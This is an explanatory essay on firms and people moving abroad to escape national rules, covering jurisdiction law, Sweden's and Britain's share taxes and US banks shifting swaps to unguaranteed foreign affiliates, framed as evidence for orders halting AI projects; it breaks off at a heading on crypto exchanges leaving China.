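# Firms and researchers that moved abroad to escape national rules, and what their cases suggest for orders to halt AI projects

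## What regulatory flight is and what it means to reach a firm abroad

Regulatory flight is the movement of an activity, a contract, a company or a person to another country to escape a national rule. The rule may be a ban, a tax or a licensing requirement. Share traders, banks, radio stations, bookmakers, scientists and patients have all moved for this reason, some lawfully and some in breach of the law of the country they left. Governments have responded in ways ranging from arresting people to repealing the rule. A government that ordered an AI developer to stop training a system would have to consider that the developer might also move abroad, and most of the evidence on what happens after such a move comes from older industries.

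### One firm and three states

Suppose that state A bans the sale of a risky kind of investment. A firm in A that sells this investment closes its office, sets up a company in state B, where the sale is legal, and sells from there to customers in state C. A is the home state, whose rule the firm left to escape. B is the host state, where the firm moved. C is a market state, where the firm has customers. One country can fill two of these roles. If the firm in B keeps selling to people in A, then A is both its home state and a market state, and A's government has more ways to reach the firm than if the firm had given up its old customers.

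The move frees the firm from the ban only if it removes the connecting factor, which is the fact that brings conduct under a law. A ban on sales by any broker with an office in A stops applying once the firm closes its office there. A ban on sales to residents of A still covers the firm in B as long as it sells to them. A ban that applies to A's citizens wherever they are still binds the founders in B unless they change nationality.

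Even a firm with no office outside B usually needs other businesses, such as a bank or card company to take in money, a host for its website, a carrier for its messages, and perhaps newspapers in C to print its advertisements. These businesses are intermediaries, meaning that an offshore firm depends on them and a state can reach them even when it cannot reach the firm.

The enforcement lag is the time between a firm's departure and the first state action that changes its conduct. Suppose the firm leaves A in January 2020. C fines it in 2021, and the firm ignores the fine. In January 2024, C orders its banks to block payments to the firm, which then stops selling there. The lag is four years because the fine did not change the firm's conduct.

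### Making a law, trying a case and enforcing a judgment

A state can reach a firm abroad in several senses. A's parliament can make it an offence for anyone in the world to sell the investment to A's residents. A's courts can then try and convict the firm, in its absence if necessary. Neither step takes any money from the firm or closes its office in B. To do that, A has to arrest somebody, seize something or compel someone to act. The power to do these things is called enforcement jurisdiction, and it stops at A's border unless another state agrees. Lawyers also generally treat a state's power to set standards for everyday conduct as a category of its own, separate from a court's power over a particular dispute (Florey, 2026).

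The classic authority is a case that began in August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, collided on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople. Two days after it arrived, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try him for what he had done aboard a French ship.

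In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. But it found no general rule against a state applying its own laws in its own courts to things done abroad, and none that barred Turkey from prosecuting Demons. By the judges' reasoning, Turkey would have broken international law if one of its warships had sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* at sea to take evidence, but it could act against Demons because he had stepped ashore.

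The distinction protects the host state's authority over its own territory. A can pass a statute or reach a verdict while B's police and courts remain the only ones enforcing the law in B, but an arrest in B by A's police would intrude on that authority.

Whom a foreign state can compel matters more to a firm than whom the state's law claims to cover. Goldsmith (1998), in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty*, called these the enforceable and putative scope of a law, and thought the first much more significant. Enforceable scope depends on what the firm has inside the state's borders. The United States could use its antitrust law to change what reinsurers did in London, because they wanted to keep their contracts with American firms. The European Community could impose hard conditions on the merger of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, two American companies with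 no factories in Europe, because both had offices, agents and contracts there. A company would have pulled out if its local business was worth less to it than the cost of following the local rules.

A state might also win its case at home and ask the host state's courts to collect, but this rarely works. Goldsmith observed that courts do not usually enforce a foreign judgment given in the defendant's absence when it penalises conduct that was legal where it took place. The judgment can still be enforced against the owners if they later travel to the state that gave it or move assets there.

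People, unlike companies, can also face extradition, the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for prosecution or punishment. Extradition rests mostly on treaties, though some countries will surrender a person without one as a courtesy. The United States ordinarily will not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States* (2007). It has treaties with over a hundred countries but not with many others, according to a longer survey by the same agency. Countries send requests through diplomatic channels, and the treaty and the law of the country of refuge determine the response. Older treaties list the offences that qualify, while newer ones tend to require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Some treaties, such as the one between the United States and the Czech Republic,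 do not oblige either side to surrender its own citizens. Where extradition is not available, the host state can sometimes deport the person under its immigration law.

Dual criminality is a serious obstacle to extradition in cases of regulatory flight. A firm that chooses B because B permits its activity has usually also protected its directors from extradition for that activity, unless prosecutors can charge something that B also punishes, such as fraud. The same protection can cover people who did not choose a country for its laws. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, describes the case of Onel de Guzman, who released the "Love Bug" computer virus from the Philippines in 2000 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. The United States had an extradition treaty with the Philippines, but releasing a virus was not an offence under Philippine law, and de Guzman never faced a charge.

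### The dispute over whether states can govern offshore activity

In the 1990s the internet made flight much easier, since a firm could move a server and leave its staff and customers where they were. Lawyers began to argue over whether national law could govern the internet. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, thought that for the most part it could not, because the network had cut four links between place and law. In their account, it weakened governments' power to control what people did online and spread the effects of that conduct evenly over the world. No local population had a better claim than any other to make the rules, and people no longer had the notice of which rules applied that a traveller gets at a border.

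Their practical argument was that a network address did not reliably show where a machine was, and that too many messages crossed borders for any customs service to inspect. They wrote that attempts to put up electronic barriers "will likely fail" because a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else.

Johnson and Post had a second argument, which would hold even if enforcement worked perfectly. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page that a Minnesota resident opened. Johnson and Post replied that, by the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate an American company whose pages people could open there, and everyone online would be subject to every country's law at once. They proposed that governments treat the network as a separate place and let its users and operators make most of its rules. They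 based this on comity, the practice by which one state's courts and officials give weight to another state's laws. Governments would keep the right to protect people on their own territory, but would use it with restraint and where vital local interests were at stake.

Goldsmith wrote his 1998 essay partly in reply. He argued that the internet, like the telephone, was a medium through which people in one country dealt with people in another, not a separate place. A country harmed by those dealings had the same right to regulate them as it had to regulate pollution that drifted over its border. He conceded that publishers could move their content abroad fairly easily, which he called "offshore regulation evasion", and that punishing them directly would rarely succeed. But a state still governed the people and property on its own soil, so it could penalise residents who bought from the offshore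 source, or regulate the companies that carried the traffic and the equipment that received it. Each measure would make the offshore service more expensive or harder to use, and he argued that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective".

The limit on enforcement also removed much of the reason to worry about Singapore and Iraq. A website owner with no presence or assets in a country had little to fear from its courts, even if its laws were written to cover the site. Large companies were more exposed, and enforcement against them could affect their customers elsewhere. CompuServe, an early online service, blocked discussion groups that broke German pornography law after Germany threatened to prosecute it. Its system could not block them for German users alone, so customers in countries where the groups were legal lost access too. Goldsmith accepted that this harmed those customers, but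 he thought any national regulation of cross-border dealings would have such effects.

With Tim Wu, another law professor, Goldsmith expanded the reply into a book, *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). Its main claim is that governments rule the internet by coercing people and companies within their borders, especially intermediaries. Yahoo, the American web company, ran auctions of Nazi goods, which were illegal to sell in France. In 2000 a French judge ordered it to keep French visitors out of those auctions. Yahoo had protested that it could not tell which visitors were French, but the court could seize its assets in France, and it withdrew the auctions.

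At the end of the 1990s, the operators of Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea six miles off the British coast, offered to host websites there, beyond the control of any government. The venture failed. As Gannon retells it in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, the operators found that they needed card companies to accept payments, telephone and satellite companies to carry the data, and internet providers to pass it on to users. Goldsmith and Wu concluded that "physical coercion by government" remained far more important than anyone had expected.

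Events have supported Goldsmith and Wu on the broad question. Woods, writing more than ten years after the book, describes states that demand local storage of data, courts that order companies to remove content, and companies that adapt their products country by country. It is less settled how far the argument extends. Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, called the book's view of the nation-state premature triumphalism. Movius (2007) objected that Goldsmith and Wu had taken on an extreme version of their opponents' position, and that the Yahoo case did not fit their picture of an internet with borders. Yahoo had taken the auctions down for everybody, so Americans lost access to goods they could legally buy.

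Kerr agreed with the book's thesis but thought its examples were carefully chosen. Many concerned companies, which are easier to find than individuals and have more to lose. He listed nine counterexamples, including spam, Russian hacking gangs and illegal online gambling, and noted that US federal prosecutors charged only about a hundred people a year with computer hacking. He thought that whether a law works online depends on whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs, which side is ahead in technology at the time, and how much money and political support enforcement takes. The compliance needed varies enormously: copyright owners can tolerate a fair amount of piracy as long as they sell enough to make new work worthwhile, but a censor fails if millions of people get round the filter. An order to halt AI training might be closer to the censor's case.

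When a firm moves from A to B, the intermediaries argument mainly supports C's power over it, because C has the customers and often the banks and carriers that serve them. A has this kind of power only if the firm still sells to people in A or depends on someone there. B has full power over the firm but, having let it in, may have little wish to use it. If the firm has cut all ties with A, A can only seek extradition, put what pressure it can on B, and use its hold over citizens who may want to come home. Johnson and Post's doubt is strongest in this case because the firm has no ties to A, which would be true with or without the internet.

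### Five outcomes and the choice of cases

A state's attempt to reach a firm or person abroad can end in several ways, and a conviction or a fine is a poor guide to whether the state got what it wanted. Five outcomes cover the cases below:

- Activity stopped: the firm or person gives up the activity, or at least gives it up for customers in the state that acted.
- Actor punished but activity continued: a state fines, jails or bankrupts someone, and the same firm or others like it carry on.
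- Firm brought under licence: the firm accepts a licence, a tax or supervision from a state whose rules it had avoided, and goes on with its business lawfully.
- Rule relaxed or repealed: the home state gives way and changes the rule that the firm or person left to escape.
- Not reached: no state takes any action that changes the conduct.

The outcome of a case can change over time, so the dates matter as much as the final result. A bookmaker that nobody has reached for ten years may then take out a licence, and a founder may go to prison while his company continues under new managers.

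The cases come from finance, cryptocurrency, broadcasting, gambling and biomedicine. To be included, a case needed an identifiable rule, a move that followed it, and a good record of what governments then did. Good records tend to exist where a state went to court or passed a new law, so the cases probably under-represent firms that left quietly and met no response. Any count of outcomes has to allow for this bias.

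## How share trading escaped Sweden's transaction tax but not Britain's

In the 1980s Sweden and Britain both taxed share trading. Large American investors soon avoided most of the Swedish tax but paid the British one almost in full, mainly because the two taxes applied to different things. Sweden taxed the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign investor could avoid the tax by using a broker in London. Britain taxed the registration of a new owner of a British company's shares, which a buyer needed wherever the trade took place.

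### What Sweden taxed

Sweden had charged a small duty on share purchases from 1908 until 1979. On 1 January 1984 it introduced a heavier tax, under which the buyer and the seller each paid 0.5 per cent of the value of a trade. An investor who bought shares and later sold them therefore paid about 1 per cent in total. Parliament doubled the rates in July 1986, which raised that total to 2 per cent.

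*Throwing sand in the gears* (Barr and Sellin) gives the budget deficit as the main economic reason for Sweden's tax. High pay in finance had also caused resentment, and trade unions called the sector unproductive. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) likewise reports that the tax's supporters objected to bright young people earning so much for work of little apparent use.

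This resentment helps explain why the tax fell on brokerage. It worked like a sales tax on the services of registered Swedish brokers. Gifts and inheritances of shares were exempt, and investors who dealt with each other directly owed nothing until their trades passed SEK 500,000 in a calendar year. Two foreign investors could trade Volvo shares through London brokers and pay no Swedish tax.

Swedish residents found the tax harder to avoid than foreigners did. To trade without a Swedish broker, they had to set up a company or a domicile abroad, and the state charged them three times the round-trip tax on any money they moved out. At the 1986 rate that came to 6 per cent, or SEK 60,000 on SEK 1 million, so leaving made sense only for someone who meant to trade often. Sweden could collect this levy because the money was still in the country when its owner decided to move it. Campbell and Froot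 conclude that foreigners tended to respond to the tax by trading abroad, and Swedes by trading less.

### How much trading moved to London

Campbell and Froot obtained figures for Stockholm's share of the trading in large Swedish companies across Stockholm, London and New York. The share averaged 61 per cent in 1988, fell to 52 per cent in 1991, and rose to 56 per cent in 1992, the first full year without the tax. For Ericsson, the most actively traded company, Stockholm's share was only 27 per cent in 1988 and had recovered to 41 per cent by 1992.

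These averages are rough because they cover a slightly different set of companies each year, give a small company the same weight as Ericsson, and leave out Oslo, which Barr and Sellin name as another destination. Stockholm's share also kept falling between 1988 and 1990, when the tax rate on shares did not change. Campbell and Froot think that brokers abroad needed time to build up staff and expertise. Barr and Sellin note that the move offshore became especially evident after Sweden lifted its controls on moving capital abroad, so the tax may not explain the whole move.

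Some Swedish shares were open to foreign owners and others only to Swedes, which allows a better test. In the shares that foreigners could own, Stockholm handled 47 per cent of trading in 1988, 40 per cent in 1991 and 50 per cent in 1992. The recovery was larger than for all shares together, as one would expect if it was mostly foreigners who had moved their trading out of Stockholm.

Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that large proportions of trading moved to London after the 1986 tax increase. Matheson (2011), in *Taxing Financial Transactions*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, cites Umlauf for a 60 per cent fall in Stockholm's trading of the eleven most active Swedish shares. Accounts of the tax often include more dramatic numbers, such as 60 per cent of the trading in those shares going to London, but some of the trading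 Stockholm lost may have stopped altogether.

Campbell and Froot had no data on the location of trading before 1988, four years after the tax began, so they could not tell how much of the trading London already had in 1983 or how much it gained in 1986. Another common claim, that more than half of all Swedish share trading had moved to London by 1990, is hard to reconcile with their finding that an average of 56 per cent took place in Stockholm that year. The claim could still be true by value if the biggest companies' shares traded mostly abroad, as Ericsson's did.

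Better evidence of avoidance comes from what investors paid. Frank Russell Securities, an American firm, recorded the trading costs of large US institutions. In 1987 they paid an average tax of 1.36% on a round trip (a purchase and a sale) in Swedish shares, when the statutory rate was 2%. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, though the statutory rate was the same. The institutions and their brokers had learned to trade in London or New York, or to deal in Sweden without a Swedish broker. Their total trading in Swedish shares showed little sign of falling, so the tax had changed where and through whom they traded much more than how much they traded.

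### Bond traders changed instruments instead of countries

In 1987 the city of Stockholm lost SEK 450 million on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurer Folksam lost SEK 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Swedish Trade Union Council, called for a tax to shrink the money markets. In January 1989 the government extended the transaction tax to bonds and other debt, at far lower rates than for shares. The tax on buying and then selling a bond with more than five years to run was 0.03 per cent, or SEK 300 on SEK 1 million.

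Even so, in the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85 per cent below its average for the summer of 1987. Trading in futures on bonds and bills was down about 98 per cent, and options trading practically disappeared. Much of the decline in futures came before the tax took effect, after the government had announced its plans in late 1987. Barr and Sellin put money-market turnover for 1989 as a whole at SEK 532 billion, down from about SEK 1,750 billion in 1988.

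Hardly any of the lost business went abroad. Investors could have traded krona bonds there, but they had cheaper alternatives at home. Trading grew in debentures, which the tax did not cover, and in variable-rate notes, which the parties could exchange without a broker. Forward-rate agreements, private contracts that fix an interest rate for a future period, replaced futures. By mid-1989 dealers had standardised these agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures had.

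The Finance Ministry had expected the tax on debt trading to raise SEK 1,500 million a year. It raised SEK 80 million in 1989 and averaged about SEK 50 million a year. Shares in Volvo have no perfect substitute, so investors who wanted them kept buying them through different brokers. But a bond trader could get nearly the same payments from an untaxed contract in Stockholm. A state that watched only for firms leaving the country would have missed the switch to untaxed contracts.

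Sweden removed the tax on debt in April 1990, halved the rates on shares in January 1991 and abolished the rest on 1 December 1991, almost eight years after the tax began. The loss of trading was one of several causes of the repeal. Campbell and Froot mention the poor revenue and the fear that the bond tax was making government borrowing more expensive. Barr and Sellin add that the budget had come into balance and that Sweden was preparing to join the European single market, where its stock exchange would face more competition.

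Finland had a similar experience. A large part of its share trading moved to London under a transaction tax, which it removed in 1992.

### Why foreigners kept paying British stamp duty

British stamp duty began as a tax on the official stamp that made a transfer of ownership legally effective. In October 1986, three months after Sweden raised its rate to 2 per cent for a purchase and sale combined, Britain cut its duty from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only the buyer pays. The duty covers shares in British companies, whether the buyer trades in London or New York, but generally does not cover the foreign shares that London brokers trade in large amounts.

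Suppose an American pension fund buys shares from a German bank and registers as their new owner. If the shares are Swedish and worth SEK 1 million, and both sides use Stockholm brokers, each pays SEK 10,000 in tax at the 1986 rate. If both use London brokers, neither owes Sweden anything. If the shares are British and worth £1 million, the fund owes £5,000 whether its broker is in London or New York. It could avoid the tax by not registering, but then it would lack a secure legal claim to the shares.

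The Frank Russell records fit this account. The American institutions paid 13 per cent of the statutory Swedish tax in 1990 and close to the full 50 basis points on British shares. Investors had plenty of reason to avoid the British duty, but they could not do so by using a foreign broker. Matheson estimates that an institution's other costs of trading shares were about 25 basis points, so the duty tripled the cost of a trade. Swedish bond traders had gone to some trouble to avoid a much smaller tax, of 3 basis points or less.

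They could, however, trade without changing the register. A bank can hold British shares in its own name and issue depositary receipts, which give their holders a claim on the shares and trade on American exchanges. When a receipt changes hands, the bank remains the registered owner, so no duty is due. Britain responded by charging 1.5 per cent, three times the normal rate, when shares go into such a scheme. On shares worth £1 million that is £15,000, but later trades in the receipts are free of duty. The charge therefore discouraged people who traded rarely from using receipts, but those who expected to trade the same shares more than three times could still save money.

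Britain charged the same triple rate when an owner turned registered shares into bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel tunnel, had registered shares in Britain and bearer shares in France, so an owner who converted British shares into French ones had to pay. Like the Swedish levy on money moved abroad, this charge applied at the point of exit, while the state could still collect it. The British charge was probably more effective because it applied to the shares whoever owned them, whereas most of the foreigners trading Swedish shares had no money in Sweden to move out.

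Depositary receipts still made up about 16 per cent of trading in British shares and receipts in the second half of 1992. Investors also turned to derivatives. Under a contract for difference, two parties agree to pay each other the change in a share's price. Neither has to buy the share, so there is no new owner to register and no duty to pay. Matheson cites an estimate that these contracts accounted for 40 per cent of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2009. Exemptions for financial firms shrank the tax base further, and the consultancy Oxera estimated in 2006 that only about a fifth of share trading on the exchange paid duty.

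Even with these gaps, the duty raised £830 million in 1992–93 and an average of £3.3 billion a year in the decade after 2000. The Swedish National Debt Office's *European Commission proposal for a directive on a common system of taxation* (2011) argued from Sweden's experience in the 1980s that any transaction tax without global reach would raise little revenue. Britain's receipts count against that claim, because it collected them without an agreement with any other country. The office's argument is stronger for government bonds, its main concern, which British stamp duty does not cover.

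The limits on enforcement that Goldsmith described also affected the British duty. Since 1986 a companion tax has applied to some purchases that never reach the register, such as purchases of shares that are resold within the exchange's two-week settlement period. Campbell and Froot report that the tax authorities did not try to collect it on deals between two foreign investors, for practical reasons. Those investors legally owed the tax, but without a registration the authorities had little means of making them pay.

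### France and Italy tax the company's shares wherever they trade

France adopted the British approach in August 2012 and Italy in March 2013, though neither country waits for a buyer to register before charging the tax. Both base the tax on which company issued the shares, unlike taxes based on the customer, such as Britain's later duty on offshore betting.

France began by charging 0.2 per cent on purchases of shares in companies with a head office in France and a market value of at least €1 billion. The tax covered 109 companies in its first year. Italy taxed shares in resident companies worth at least €500 million, at a base rate of 0.1 per cent for trades on an exchange and 0.2 per cent for private trades, with slightly higher rates in 2013. Both taxes still applied if the trade moved to London. Both countries also taxed depositary receipts, France from December 2012, so investors could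 not avoid the tax by buying the American version of a share.

Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, compared shares covered by the French and Italian transaction taxes with similar shares that were not, including Dutch ones for France. Trading no longer moved abroad on any notable scale. Coelho attributes this to investors now having easier ways to avoid tax, though they also had little to gain by moving, because the tax applied equally in Paris and London. Investors responded strongly in other ways. Some bought before the tax began, held shares for longer or switched to different instruments and trading platforms. The largest effect was a sharp fall in high-frequency trading on exchanges. Revenue in both countries fell short of official forecasts, and Coelho traced up to 60 per cent of the shortfall to these responses.

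## How US banks moved swaps to foreign affiliates

In 2013 and 2014 the largest American banks took much of their trading in swaps, a type of derivative, outside US rules by removing a promise from their contracts. Foreigners who avoided Sweden's share tax had needed a broker in London, but the banks already owned London subsidiaries, and their traders could stay at the same desks. The parent companies remained in the United States under American supervision, so the US government kept its power over them.

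### What a parent's guarantee does

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on an interest rate, a price or another benchmark. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. In a credit default swap, one side pays the other if a borrower defaults, much as an insurer would.

Large banks deal in swaps with clients and with one another, often through foreign affiliates. An affiliate is a separate company in the same group and can fail while its parent survives, so clients wanted the parent in New York to guarantee the affiliate's payments. The industry's standard contract had provided for such guarantees since 1992, according to *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (Greenberger, 2018), a critical study by a former official of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main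 US regulator of swaps.

In 2008, losses made in London fell on the insurer AIG in the United States because it had guaranteed credit default swaps that a subsidiary sold largely through a London office. The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) records that AIG avoided default only with more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It also describes how the investment bank Bear Stearns lent money in 2007 to two failing hedge funds that it sponsored in the Cayman Islands, though no guarantee or other legal duty required it to support them.

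### How the guarantee became the test

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Act required swap dealers to register, report their trades and put up collateral. They also had to trade the most common swaps on electronic platforms and pass them through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and absorb the loss if one defaults. The Act covers activities abroad only if they have a "direct and significant" link to US commerce or effect on it, or if they break CFTC rules against evasion.

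*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, traced this clause to Gary Gensler, then CFTC chairman. A Republican congressman had proposed to exempt the banks' overseas operations, and Gensler's staff wrote an alternative that seemed to do the same but left room for exceptions. Greenberger instead credits Senate drafters, who were reacting to a Supreme Court ruling that a statute applies abroad only if Congress says so clearly.

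In late 2010 one of Gensler's legal aides told the commission that the clause gave it authority over US banks' trading worldwide. Thirteen global banks hired a lawyer, Edward Rosen, to fight this reading. Between 2010 and 2013 the five largest US banks met CFTC officials more than 300 times. Gensler lost his dependable majority on the five-member commission when a Democrat left in late 2011 and the replacement, Mark Wetjen, was more sympathetic to the banks.

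In its July 2013 guidance, the CFTC treated a foreign affiliate much like a US bank if a US parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. All of the affiliate's dealing counted towards the threshold for registering as a dealer. Most of the trading rules applied even to its swaps with foreign dealers, although the parties could sometimes follow equivalent foreign rules instead. The CFTC generally did not apply those rules to a swap between two foreign firms if neither had a US guarantee. It made an exception for affiliates that passed the risks of their swaps back to US companies in the same group, but did not intend the exception to cover affiliates of swap dealers.

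The CFTC defined a guarantee broadly and looked to "the substance, rather than the form" of an arrangement. A parent's formal commitment to fund its affiliate's losses counted, whatever the contract called it, but an unwritten expectation that the parent would step in did not. Eight senators had asked the CFTC to look beyond explicit guarantees, because market pressure could make parents pay anyway. Citigroup had warned in August 2012 that US firms might have to remove parental support from their foreign subsidiaries to stay competitive, so the CFTC knew about this way to avoid its rules almost a year before it issued the guidance.

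Greenberger describes the exemption as the product of an obscure footnote, one of 662. That footnote lets a dealer rely on a foreign client's written statement that no US person has guaranteed the client's side of the swap. But the main-text sentence it is attached to plainly exempts swaps with foreign parties that have no US guarantee. The CFTC therefore did not hide the exemption, though it may not have foreseen how many contracts the banks would change.

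### One swap with and without the guarantee

Suppose a New York bank's London subsidiary agrees a five-year swap on €100 million with a French bank. The French bank pays a fixed 2 per cent, or €2 million a year, and the subsidiary pays the market rate. If that rate rises to 3 per cent, the subsidiary pays €3 million and receives €2 million, so it loses €1 million a year. Under the 2013 guidance, the US rules on clearing, collateral and trading platforms apply to the swap because the New York parent has guaranteed the subsidiary's payments, even though both parties are foreign companies.

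The two sides then sign an amendment that removes the guarantee. The French bank can no longer claim against the parent if the subsidiary fails, and those US rules no longer apply to the swap. The same trader still manages the swap, and the parent still owns the subsidiary. Unless the subsidiary has hedged the position, the loss of €1 million a year still appears in the group's consolidated accounts. The parent's legal position differs only if the subsidiary fails, because the parent may then refuse to pay the subsidiary's debts. It may still choose to pay them to protect its reputation, as Bear Stearns tried to do for its funds.

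The amendment would not have worked with every client. If the subsidiary had made the swap with a pension fund in Chicago, US rules would have applied with or without a guarantee, because the fund was based in the US.

Greenberger reports that the banks' American staff agreed to swaps in the United States, and the banks then assigned the contracts to foreign subsidiaries that they did not guarantee. In November 2013 CFTC staff advised that US trading rules generally applied when a foreign dealer regularly used people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute its swaps. Twelve days later they suspended this advice for foreign dealers registered with the CFTC, and repeatedly extended the suspension.

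### How much business moved

About a month after the guidance, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the dealers' trade body, sent its members standard wording for removing guarantees. According to Levinson, most of the big banks began to use the gap soon after Gensler left the CFTC at the end of 2013. Michael Beaton, a derivatives lawyer, estimated that the five largest had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. Some clients objected to losing their claim on the parent. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank, according to the fund's lawyer, and the fund signed.

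Levinson reported that US banks' monthly business in euro interest rate swaps between dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. ISDA's *Cross-Border Fragmentation of Global Derivatives* (2015), which uses data from a London clearing house, shows the US market shrinking from €1,156 billion to €127 billion over the same months, then recovering to €341 billion by December 2014.

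Levinson called these data misleading because the US banks were trading as vigorously as before. When a bank booked a swap through a London affiliate without a guarantee, the swap appeared in the data as a European bank's trade. Much of the apparent fall therefore came from reclassifying the same banks' trades.

The timing suggests that the removal of guarantees explains only part of the decline. ISDA's monthly figures imply that the US market fell from about €1 trillion in September 2013 to about €360 billion in October, a drop that accounts for more than half of the whole decline. In October, platforms that served Americans had to register with the CFTC and follow its new rules. According to Levinson, most of the banks removed their guarantees later. Some of the early decline probably came from dealers who traded through a different office or stopped dealing with US banks.

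*Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2016), a Bank of England working paper, used confidential records of individual trades to see who had moved. In euro swaps, trades between US and non-US dealers fell abruptly from 20 per cent of daily volume to 5 per cent. The whole decline came from dealers with desks in several countries, which shifted most of their trading with other dealers to desks outside the United States, mainly in Europe. Neither their trades with clients nor dollar swaps showed the same pattern. Americans dominated the dollar market, so moving it abroad would probably have been impractical.

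Benos and colleagues thought the dealers moved the swaps to keep their market power. A dealer could not easily refuse to trade with a newcomer on a US platform, but it could choose its counterparties elsewhere. The rules increased competition where they applied. Dollar swaps that had to trade on platforms became 12 to 19 per cent more liquid than comparable euro swaps, which saved investors roughly $3 million to $6 million a day. The trading records are consistent with this motive but do not prove it, since dealers might also have moved to avoid other costs of the US rules.

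### Whether the risk left the United States

Rosen told Reuters that the banks had acted lawfully and in line with the CFTC's stated policy. Bank executives said they had little choice, because European exchanges were turning US banks away to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction and foreign clients were threatening to use other banks. In a private 2014 memo to its members, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a lobby group, also argued that if a guarantee carried risk into the United States, removing it reduced that risk, and that regulators should encourage the practice.

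Critics replied that the parent would still have to rescue a large subsidiary. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Reuters that the gap had let predatory behaviour move to less regulated places. Greenberger called the practice an evasion of the Act and argued that American taxpayers would still bear the cost if swaps in a foreign subsidiary brought down a US bank.

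Americans for Financial Reform (2014), a coalition that had warned of the gap two years earlier, cited a statement by the rating agency Fitch that supported the critics. Fitch said that removing guarantees would not immediately affect its ratings of the foreign subsidiaries, because it regarded them as core parts of their groups. Investors told Reuters that the prices clients paid had hardly changed. Clients who believed that the parents would abandon their subsidiaries should have demanded better terms. This evidence counts against the lobby group's argument, at least for the large subsidiaries that the banks used. The coalition accepted that the argument might hold for a subsidiary that had its own capital and was legally walled off from the parent, if its clients knew that they could expect no help.

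### The CFTC's response

Gensler's successor, Timothy Massad, promised to investigate. In a London speech reported in Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*, he proposed that CFTC rules apply to a foreign unit if its results were part of a US parent's consolidated accounts, instead of depending on a guarantee. A bank would have had to give up control of the subsidiary to escape this test, rather than just amend a contract.

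The CFTC would not have needed British help to enforce such a rule, because it could have acted against the parent in New York. The Federal Reserve already supervised the banks' operations worldwide, and some CFTC duties, such as reporting, still applied abroad. Americans for Financial Reform pointed out that the Act covered any swap with a significant effect on US commerce, and that a federal court had recently upheld this authority. The swaps had escaped because of the test the CFTC chose in 2013, which it had the power to change.

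The CFTC changed the test slowly. In June 2015 Massad announced a proposal to apply the collateral rules to US banks' overseas operations. The CFTC adopted a final rule on cross-border collateral in May 2016, nearly three years after ISDA circulated its wording. In October 2016 it proposed wider rules on registration and business conduct, which covered foreign subsidiaries included in a US parent's consolidated accounts. Greenberger thought these would have closed the gap completely. The CFTC had not finalized them when Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and it withdrew them in January 2020.

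In July 2020 the CFTC approved *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020), which relaxed its 2013 policy. A guarantee now counted only if the other party to the swap had a legal right to claim against the guarantor. The CFTC dropped its separate treatment of affiliates that passed their risks back to the United States, and stopped treating the use of American staff as a reason to apply its rules. It left clearing, reporting and platform trading to later rules.

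The new rule did cover some subsidiaries without a guarantee. A "significant risk subsidiary" had to belong to a US group with more than $50 billion in assets and account for a large enough share of its parent's revenue, capital or assets. But the CFTC excluded any subsidiary of a group supervised by the Federal Reserve, and any whose host state had capital standards in line with international norms and comparable collateral rules. The CFTC estimated that the category would contain "few, if any" companies.

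The CFTC's chairman defended these exclusions in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap* (Tarbert 2020). The category was for a firm like AIG that set up a foreign subsidiary without guaranteeing its swaps. For banks, he thought the CFTC should leave oversight of dealing abroad to the Federal Reserve, which examined their foreign subsidiaries much as it did domestic ones. He also cited a 2012 complaint from the European Commission and the finance ministers of Britain, France and Japan that the CFTC's approach could split global markets. Since then, most large economies had adopted similar swap rules. The European Union had introduced its own platform-trading rules in January 2018, so a US bank had less to gain by booking a swap in Europe than in 2013.

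In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, Berkovitz (2020) objected that Congress had already tried relying on bank supervision alone. A 2000 law left swaps largely to bank supervisors, who failed to prevent the build-up of risk before 2008, and Congress then required separate regulation of the swaps market as well. He expected the new rule to encourage banks to move more swaps into foreign subsidiaries. Over a recent one-year period, several US banks had already booked more than 10 per cent of their swaps with other banks through such subsidiaries, and some had booked close to half.

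## How crypto exchanges and bitcoin miners left China

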